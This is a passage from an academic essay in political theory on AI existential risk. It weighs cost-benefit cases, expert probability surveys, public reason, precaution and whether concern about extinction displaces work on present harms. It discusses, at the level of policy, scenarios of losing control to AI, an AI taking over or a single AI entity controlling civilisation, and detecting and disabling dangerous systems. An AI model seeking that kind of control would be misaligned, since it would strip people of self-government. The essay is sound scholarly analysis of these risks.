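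The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but the exercise only restates the estimate. With their preferred figures, the argument still holds if the estimate is off by a factor of about twenty, but not if it is off by a factor of a thousand, as in the example above.

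The case is much firmer for pandemics than for AI. Pandemics about as bad as COVID-19 have occurred roughly once a century, and Shulman and Thornley show that the measures against them would pay for themselves on that record alone, without any guess about extinction. AI has no such record. But the AI measures account for at most $10 billion of the package's cost, so the package could pass the test even if they were useless. On their most conservative figures, even a reduction of about one in 65,000 in the decade's risk of catastrophe would justify spending the $10 billion.

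Other economists have reached far larger sums. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture given in May 2026 by Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, and published by the Australian Treasury, reports work by Charles Jones on how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In the baseline version, in which people care only about themselves, the figure is above 8%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from COVID-19. One per cent of American GDP is around $300 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley found uses for about $1 billion a year on AI. The figures differ in kind, since Jones estimates what safety would be worth and Shulman and Thornley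 estimate what particular measures would cost. Even together, they would give a government little help in deciding how much to put in next year's budget.

### Future generations and the time of perils

Longtermists also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Humanity could otherwise last long enough for them to outnumber the present population many times over, and on some moral views the loss of those future lives would outweigh almost anything that could happen to people now.

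Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot use this version because it would have to keep paying for smaller and smaller reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics and to win people over to anything beyond it. If Americans became willing to pay $5 each a year for refuges, for example, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. This approach leaves open whether institutions owe future people more than present voters want to give.

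Thorstad argues that very high existential risk weakens the case for longtermism, although longtermists often believe the risk is that high and think it strengthens their case. In the simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, while at 0.1% it is worth 999, so surviving this century adds much less value if every later century is also very dangerous. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever r is. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

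A longtermist who believes that the risk is high can get an astronomical value for reducing it only if the danger is brief and the risk then falls to a very low level. Writers on the subject call this brief period the *time of perils*. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during that period is 20% a century.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
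|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person's own life. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but a long life ahead if they survive, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. Someone who faces those odds every day for a year will almost certainly die, and does better to enjoy the time left.

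Longtermists have offered several reasons to expect the drop in risk. Humanity may grow wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, or people may settle other planets. Thorstad finds none of these reasons strong enough. Settling Mars would help against an asteroid, but a few colonists would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

In a footnote, however, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage all the other risks. That possibility matters most for AI, and the objection doesn't apply to it. But a single entity with enough control to keep the risk of extinction near zero for thousands of years would be very hard to tell apart from the permanent loss of control that counts as an existential catastrophe. A longtermist who relies on this possibility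 has to explain how people would still govern themselves once such an entity was in control.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. But a tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous amount by any ordinary standard, and Thorstad allows that some measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today. The objection therefore doesn't refute Shulman and Thornley's argument. Political theorists should use that version because it needs fewer controversial premises and a democracy could act on it.

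### What the experts say

Theory alone does not give the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) reconstruct the standard argument that humans might lose control of an AI system. The argument concludes that people could build a system that threatens humanity's existence, but it does not establish how likely they are to do so. Vold and Harris add that because the event would be unprecedented, any claim about when or how it might occur is subjective, and nobody can check it against data. People therefore ask experts for their estimates.

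In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research organisation AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. With the most extreme tenth of the answers excluded, the rest ranged from 0% to 70%. Other respondents received two differently worded versions of the question, and Leigh reports that the median was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

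The question gives no date and combines two very different outcomes, so two researchers who both answered 5% may have been predicting different things. Paul Christiano's estimate depends heavily on how the outcome is defined. The 20% that Volacu quoted is for most humans dying soon after powerful AI is built. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46%, his figure for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in some way.

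The results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question before the event began. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are not a random sample, and something similar may be true to a lesser degree of people who answer long surveys about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers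 consider existential risk a concern.

A larger survey did not ask for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Of the 4,260 people whose responses they used, 3,718 answered this question. Only 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. They present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, but it doesn't contradict the median of 5%, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and worry more about something that is already happening. Another 4% named alignment and control, which at least overlaps with existential risk. The answers also date from June and July 2024, before reasoning models came into use.

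The most useful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), because they specify both an outcome and dates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. The answer depended heavily on how fast AI develops up to 2030:

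| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Median risk by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are for a catastrophe, and the chance of extinction should be lower. In an older tournament, held in 2022, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions, put them at 9% and 1%.

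"Catastrophic" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The study's threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a single very bad cyberattack could reach, so its estimates can't be compared directly with the panel's 1%.

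The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts and chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, sensibly does not offer a probability for a loss of control, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely one is. It describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed.

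Agreement on a figure of 10% does little to make up for the lack of data, because it mainly shows that the figure has been repeated. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including earlier surveys. People also reuse earlier estimates. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 10% for AI in their calculation, and Leigh uses Ord's figures to show that AI and pandemics make up about three-quarters of all existential risk.

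### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

*AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base decisions on estimates like these. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no tested theory. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and there is no way to find out whose judgment is good. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million will almost never be proved wrong, because the event probably won't happen in either case.

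Narayanan also co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which set up the panel of 339 experts behind the institute's forecasts. His involvement makes sense because the panel was meant to produce precise forecasts that events can refute, such as the median prediction that AI will use 7% of American electricity by 2030. In a few years it will be clear how accurate those forecasts were, but not whether the people who were right about electricity are good at predicting extinction.

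Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 5% as a measurement. But governments still need some estimate, since a government that does nothing about a risk is also acting on a view of how large it is. For a cheap policy, the estimate can be very rough. The $10 billion for AI safety needs to lower the risk by only one part in 65,000 to be worthwhile, so officials only have to decide whether the risk is big enough for a reduction of that size to be possible, not whether it is 1% or 10%. For a policy that would sacrifice much more, such as a ban on frontier AI lasting decades, the difference between 0.1% and 10% matters a great deal, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is very damaging.

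A more basic problem is that the surveys measure the level of risk, while the formula requires the change in risk that a policy would cause. A policy is worth nothing against a 10% risk that no government can affect, but one that halves a 0.01% risk saves 17,000 expected lives in a country of 340 million. The institute's comparison of slow and rapid progress comes closest to what is needed, because many of its forecasters said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But a world with slow progress may differ from one with rapid progress in many other ways, and the forecasts don't show how any government could slow progress down.

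Another approach at least shows where politics might matter. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, discusses a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what could prevent it. They give four possibilities: the technology might hit a scientific barrier, humanity might ban dangerous research, the systems might have goals that lead them to leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has an even chance of failing, given that the others have failed, the risk is about 6%. If each fails four times out of five, it is about 41%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step therefore produce a huge disagreement about the total risk, which may partly explain why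 experts' estimates are so far apart. The inputs are still subjective, but the method gives people definite questions to argue about. One of these, whether governments could agree on a ban and enforce it, is something political theorists can discuss much more usefully than the total risk.

### Contested estimates and public reason

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their essay that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is close to what Rawls called *public reason*, the requirement that basic political decisions rest on reasons that citizens with different worldviews can accept. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls allows citizens to appeal to common sense and to the methods and conclusions of science, if these are not controversial.

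The value at stake passes this test easily if the argument is about people alive now. Citizens of every religion and none can accept that the government should try to stop them all from being killed. The longtermist version does much worse, because it depends on the claim that something is lost when people never come to exist, which many reasonable people deny.

The probability is harder to deal with. On a strict reading of Rawls's condition, no estimate of existential risk from AI is admissible, because all of them are controversial. But the estimate that the risk is negligible is controversial too, and so are the enormous benefits that companies predict when they argue against regulation. If all of these are excluded, a government has no basis for a decision. Defenders of the strict reading could reply that freedom is the default and that only those who want to restrict it have to justify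 themselves. That reply works for conduct that mainly affects the person who engages in it, but it is much less convincing for conduct that may kill other people. The two sides disagree about whether training a frontier model is conduct of that kind.

On a better reading, public reason depends less on the probability estimate than on the reasoning behind it. Officials could publish the range of estimates, the evidence behind each step and what would change their minds, and then prefer measures that make sense across most of the range. A duty to report serious incidents is reasonable whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and a citizen who thinks 10% absurd can still accept it, perhaps because of ordinary cybercrime. For a long ban, a government would need better evidence to win over people who now reject the high estimates. Public reason is therefore a fairly demanding test for drastic action and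 an easy one for modest action, which seems about right given how little anyone knows.

### Precaution

Some people conclude that expected value is the wrong tool here. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had become so powerful that nobody could predict its long-term effects. When forecasts conflict and the stakes are that high, Jonas wants people to give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. They don't have to calculate how likely the bad prognosis is, so long as it is a serious possibility. He reasons that people may gamble with what is their own, but not with the existence of humanity as a whole.

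Leigh partly agrees with Jonas, arguing that when a mistake would be terminal, uncertainty is itself a reason to put more weight on prevention, because nobody could learn from the failure and try again. But Leigh keeps the economist's method of weighing costs against benefits, so a large enough benefit could still justify the risk, which Jonas rules out.

Jonas doubted that democracies could follow the rule. Elected governments answer to present interests, and people who do not yet exist have no vote and no lobby. He thought democracies might be unable, at least for a time, to make the sacrifices ahead, and considered whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might do better. Leigh's account of why governments spend too little on prevention supports the diagnosis. The costs come now, the benefits spill over to other countries and later generations, and a minister who succeeds can point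 only to a disaster that did not happen.

It doesn't support the remedy. A tyrant has present interests too, above all in staying in power, and nobody can correct a badly informed one. The diagnosis may also be too gloomy for this case. If Shulman and Thornley are right, many useful measures are in the interest of people who are alive and can vote, so a democracy would not have to sacrifice much to adopt them. In the institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These experts, at any rate, do not think such action is beyond democracies. (Emergency powers are a separate worry, because a government can use an extreme threat to escape democratic control.)

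The standard objection to precaution is that it can forbid every option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each carries some risk of disaster. For example, building superintelligence might kill everyone, but refusing to build it might leave humanity unable to stop an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. If only the careful countries refuse, the careless ones may also build it first.

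Jonas's partial answer is that one may risk everything to avert the greatest evil, but never to gain the greatest good. So the hope of abolishing disease or poverty does not justify gambling with human existence. This defeats many of the arguments AI companies make, but it does not settle the pandemic example, in which both choices risk extinction. To choose between them, people have to ask which extinction is more likely, even though the rule was supposed to make such probabilities unnecessary.

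In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this result by limiting when the principle applies. He borrowed the conditions from Rawls's discussion of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is appropriate when people have no reliable probabilities, when the riskier options have outcomes they cannot accept, and when they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

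AI meets the condition about probabilities, and the incidents of 2026 made the feared outcome slightly more realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Someone with an incurable disease may care very much about what advanced AI could do in the next ten years, and may not be able to live without it. The condition is much easier to meet for a pause of a year or two than for a permanent ban, because a pause mostly delays the gains. Gardiner's form of precaution can therefore support slowing down when the danger is especially unclear, but it gives much weaker support to stopping for good.

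### From the stakes to the job

Even if existential risk from AI matters more than anything else in politics, it doesn't follow that political theorists should work on it. A famine may be the most important thing happening in a country, and its musicologists may still have nothing to contribute. The missing premise is that theorists could make a difference here, and a bigger one than they would make elsewhere.

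The formula doesn't help to establish this, because it is too easy to satisfy. Twenty theorists who work for ten years at $170,000 a year each cost $34 million. In a country of 340 million people, with each life valued at $10 million, that spending is justified if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in a hundred million. Nobody could show whether the theorists had achieved this, and the same calculation might justify funding twenty poets. The size of the stakes therefore can't settle which work to do, and the decision has to rest on what theorists can contribute.

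Leigh faced the same gap for economists and dealt with it better than Volacu did. The lecture begins with the stakes but spends much of its time on what economics can explain. Safety is a public good, so each country hopes that others will pay for it. Firms capture most of the profit from a more capable system but bear only a small part of the danger. Growth theory covers how much a technology produces but usually omits its effect on the *hazard rate*, the chance in each period that everything ends. An economist who doubts every estimate of extinction could still find these problems worth studying.

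Political theorists can make a similar case, and several of the problems in this argument already belong to their field. Someone has to say what is lost if humanity survives but no longer governs itself, since the formula counts that loss as zero. Governments need to know which contested estimates they may act on when citizens disagree, and a precautionary rule is not much use until somebody has decided who may declare the bad prognosis serious. None of this work requires an opinion on whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and Volacu was right that the subject needs people who specialize in institutions. That doesn't settle how many it needs. Leigh wants economists to ask about the hazard rate alongside productivity and the distribution of gains, but doesn't suggest that they stop studying recessions.

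## Whether attention to extinction displaces other work

Leigh wants economists to add extinction to the subjects they study, but many critics think this would draw attention away from other problems. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price discusses the editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them.

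Critics usually conflate three claims: that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, that it diverts money and legislators' time, and that it diverts scholars. An experiment can test the first. Testing the second requires estimating what donors and governments would have done otherwise. Part of the third follows from the fact that a scholar can't work on two papers at once.

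### Public concern

The best evidence on public worry comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about harms AI already causes, or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

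Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how it affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
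|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about three false positives at the usual 5% threshold, so they adjusted for it. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly different from zero, and distraction would have produced a fall. The fall of 0.42, the one real hint of distraction, just missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The 95% confidence interval implied by that experiment's figures is about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.4. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

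A survey experiment can't measure the effect of years of news coverage. These participants read five headlines once, and by 2024 many people in the control group had probably read about AI and extinction. The control group also read nothing, whereas a newspaper that prints a story about extinction usually leaves out some other story.

The rating scales are a bigger problem because participants could give every risk the top score and never had to choose between them. Distraction matters most when people do have to choose, as an editor does with one front page or a voter with one vote. Some of the experiments also asked people to rank outcomes, but Hoes and Gilardi test the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between extinction and present harms would be a much harder test.

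An earlier experiment by Friedrich supports the same conclusion. Häggström (2024) reports in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that people who had first been exposed to worries about AI safety gave more support to work on problems such as bias and misinformation. Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with the safety researchers, doesn't think this is conclusive either.

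Talk of extinction may also displace worry about quite different problems. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to threats. Their main example is Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, which is so vivid that it interferes with people's judgment of future risks. They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's claim that people have a "finite pool of worry" to spread over all their concerns. They expect people to worry less about climate change as a result, because it has no charisma.

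Hoes and Gilardi's main results don't settle whether worry about AI displaces worry about the climate, because they compare worries about AI with one another. Two worries about AI could easily reinforce each other while both reduce worry about the climate. But if so, a campaign against biased algorithms would also reduce worry about the climate. Agar and Vilaça's argument is therefore a reason to be careful with any vivid story about AI, but not much of a reason to focus on present harms rather than extinction.

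### Money and legislation

Institutions could neglect present harms even if nobody's worries changed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which does not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, gives the clearest account of how attention to extinction might distract institutions. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have to choose, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They were responding to a May 2023 statement, signed by the heads of several AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". They accept some research on extinction but object to the word "priority",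 because putting one problem near the top pushes others down. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the same word because they thought global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems humanity faces.

Richards and colleagues also write that a government afraid of losing control of AI might restrict the open release of models, which could make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. Legislators would have to choose between preventing loss of control and keeping AI transparent and competitive, even if they had time to work on both.

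In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into premises and found little support for most of them. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but their reasoning is easy to check. For example, critics say that talk of extinction creates hype that attracts investment. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm.

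Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models and signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. They conclude that politicians did not stop addressing present harms, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs.

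The California case is weaker evidence than it looks. A vetoed bill can take up as much of a legislature's time as a signed one, and the deepfake bills might have been stronger if fewer people had been arguing about catastrophe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite critics who use the same vetoed bill as evidence that American debate has drifted towards speculative threats. Neither side offers evidence about what California's legislators would otherwise have done with the time, which is needed to decide between these readings.

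Häggström describes the two possibilities more abstractly. If the total attention and money for AI's effects on society is fixed, work on extinction takes some of it from work on present harms. But interest in extinction may also increase the total, and some of the increase may go to present harms. Häggström reads the evidence from 2023 as showing that work on present harms gained attention and resources in the months after extinction became news. ChatGPT was making everything about AI more prominent in those months, so this is weak evidence that talk of extinction helped, though it does count against the idea that such talk did serious immediate damage.

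The critics' best-known funding figure comes from a position paper by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* (Müller and Spielkamp) reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research. The number comes from a 2023 forum post and is out of date. More importantly, it doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has, and many effective altruists also give to global health. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why effective altruists would "invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If the money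 would otherwise have gone to malaria prevention, AI ethics loses very little compared with people at risk of malaria.

Müller and Spielkamp's better argument is that work on present dangers and work on distant ones could support each other, but not if one side relies on the longtermist calculation, in which extinction outweighs every violation of rights that affects only the living. A legislator who accepted that calculation would have little reason to spend time on welfare algorithms. The objection is much weaker against Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing extinction, which rests on the interests of people alive today.

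Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a different complaint about money in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*. They observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on advanced models. Of the evidence here, the companies' cuts come closest to showing money moving from one kind of work to the other, although a company can cut one team and fund another for unrelated reasons.

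Lazar and Nelson mainly object that a purely technical safety programme cannot deal with present or future dangers, because these also depend on the people and institutions that use the technology. In a passage quoted by Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, they argue that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

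The critics' argument also applies to the likelier futures. Someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment also accepts a 95% chance that humanity avoids both. In many of those futures AI will have changed work, war and government a great deal, and research on preventing the worst outcome may give people very little guidance on living with those changes. This is the critics' strongest point, and it holds even if the risk is serious. However, it is a reason to do both kinds of work, and it doesn't settle how much of each to do.

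A survey of European experts shows how some people close to policy would weigh existential risk against nearer-term risks. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 specialists to a *Policy Delphi*, a survey in several rounds that tries to bring out disagreements among experts. The study appeared in December 2025, but the experts answered in mid-2024. In the first round, "multiple respondents" (the study doesn't give the number) wrote that near and medium-term risks to society concerned them more than long-term existential risk. Asked about threats to democratic societies, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power and 41% about algorithmic discrimination.

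Only 22 people answered that round, so 55% means twelve of them. A panel like this is good for collecting well-informed people's reasons, but not for estimating how many European experts hold a view. A preference for nearer risks also doesn't show that talk of extinction has taken anything away from them. The panel is more useful as evidence that legislators' time is scarce, since about four in five respondents expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One respondent also thought that the language of safety, though partly reductive, was what could make international cooperation possible.

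Talk of extinction may also put legislators off AI safety. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that people who hear AI safety described only as preventing extinction may conclude that safeguards matter only in extreme cases, and that practical lawmakers may dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. Critics of AI companies fear almost the opposite. An article in Scientific American accuses the companies of using existential risk to draw regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Both could happen, with different legislators. The remedy for the first problem is to describe the danger more carefully, and for the second it is to ignore the companies.

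### A scholar's hours

Jecker and colleagues, who are bioethicists and philosophers, mainly criticize scholarship on AI ethics. They argue that "calamity thinking" in this literature pushes aside present harms, the benefits of AI, and unrelated existential risks such as nuclear war and antibiotic resistance. Their demand for consistency is reasonable, since it would be odd to halt AI for fear of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons. But they do not measure whether attention is being diverted, and they conclude that scholars should take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, a recommendation Volacu could accept.

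The available count of publications is small and doesn't suggest that work on extinction has become dominant. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic journals for work on existential risk from AI. They found 188 publications after removing duplicates and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers, across all disciplines, that were mainly about the subject. The count leaves out much of the debate, which takes place in books, blogs and other work without peer review. It also doesn't show what these researchers would otherwise have written about.

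Volacu argues on Justice Everywhere that other work displaces attention to extinction, rather than the reverse. Volacu compares academics to the drunk man in an old joke who lost his keys across the street but looks for them under a lamppost because the light is better there. In Volacu's view, academic careers reward work on topics that are easier to study, and political philosophers in particular dislike uncertainty and often design thought experiments to remove it.

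The man in the joke may be right to search under the lamp. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the keys are across the street, where it is dark, and a 20% chance that they are under the lamp. An hour's search will find them nine times out of ten if they are under the lamp, but only one time in ten if they are across the street. He has an 18% chance of finding them in an hour under the lamp and an 8% chance across the street, so he should start under the lamp. If he finds nothing, a second hour there has only about a 2% chance of success, against almost 10% across the street.

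Familiar topics can deserve to be studied first without deserving all of a field's attention, and political philosophers have already spent a great deal of time on theirs. The streetlight argument, that scholars favor topics they already know how to study, is therefore a decent case for having some of them work on less familiar ones, but not all of them, because scholars don't know in advance where the most valuable work lies.

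Volacu's complaint about incentives could also apply to work on extinction. In the published version of *Big bang, low bar*, Price mentions a 2023 Washington Post article about how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". Where donors pay for fellowships on existential risk, a young scholar may find that topic easier to pursue than welfare algorithms.

### Who should do it

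Volacu's claim that nothing is lost by doing both may be true of public concern, but it is false of a single theorist, because time spent on treaties to control superintelligence can't also be spent on predictive policing. A discipline can do more of one without doing less of the other only if it gains people or money, or if the same work serves both purposes. For example, a theory of when a government may order a company to switch off an AI system would be useful whether the system threatened humanity or wrongly refused people welfare payments. But research on racial bias in police software and research on treaty design contribute little to each other.

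This makes Volacu's suggestion that the duty is collective more important than its one sentence in the post implies. If the duty belongs to the profession, the profession has to divide the work, and the size of the stakes doesn't determine how. It should base the division on which work is neglected and what each person would have to give up.

In the papers they read, Bareis and colleagues found plenty of speculation about machines that outgrow human control but very little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Political theorists already know these neglected subjects, so the first few who apply them to existential risk should add a good deal, though later ones should add much less.

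Suppose one theorist could write four good papers a year on welfare algorithms or two on the control of AI laboratories, and a second could write one on either. The first gives up two papers on algorithms for every paper on laboratories, while the second gives up only one. The second therefore has what economists call a *comparative advantage* in writing about laboratories, and should write about them even though the first could write more papers on them. So the most talented people in the field don't automatically have a duty to work on extinction.

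Theorists of emergency powers, international agreements or corporate power would give up relatively little by turning to extinction risk, because much of what they know carries over. Someone who has spent ten years on discrimination in welfare systems could use little of that expertise after switching. Volacu's claim that political philosophers are independent enough to speak freely applies only to those with stable posts, and it would be unfair to expect a lecturer on a one-year contract to take the same risk with an unfamiliar subject. Placing the duty first on tenured theorists in a few specialities also makes it less likely that everyone will wait for somebody else to start.

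Any division of labour could produce two camps that ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which researchers on AI safety and AI ethics deal with their differences, namely confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging". Yudkowsky seems content with separate compartments. He told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and ensuring that banks use it to lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Nelson replied in the same article that work on AI safety had included a broad range of harms from the start.

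Yudkowsky is right that work on present harms and work on existential risk need different expertise. But political theorists would be mistaken to separate them, because both involve questions about who controls the AI companies and who can overrule them, and both projects could easily neglect those questions if they were split. The split would make even less sense if present harms can accumulate into an existential loss, since some of the people who study welfare algorithms would then already be working on existential risk.

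## Risks that arrive through ordinary political change

If harms like those of a bad welfare algorithm can add up to an irreversible loss, theorists don't really face the choice Risse and Volacu argued over, between studying foreseeable technological change and studying existential risk. Several writers have made similar arguments since 2022. They are right about some existential risks, but probably not about the one Volacu's post begins with, in which powerful AI kills most people within a few years.

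### Decisive and accumulative risk

Writers on existential risk have mostly had a single event in mind. Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment of human history. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of risk *decisive* and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

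In the decisive version of AI existential risk, one superintelligent system affects every part of society at once. In the accumulative version, many ordinary AI systems each damage a few parts, and the damage spreads along the connections between them, as a failed power station overloads its neighbours. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack takes out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any official source, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

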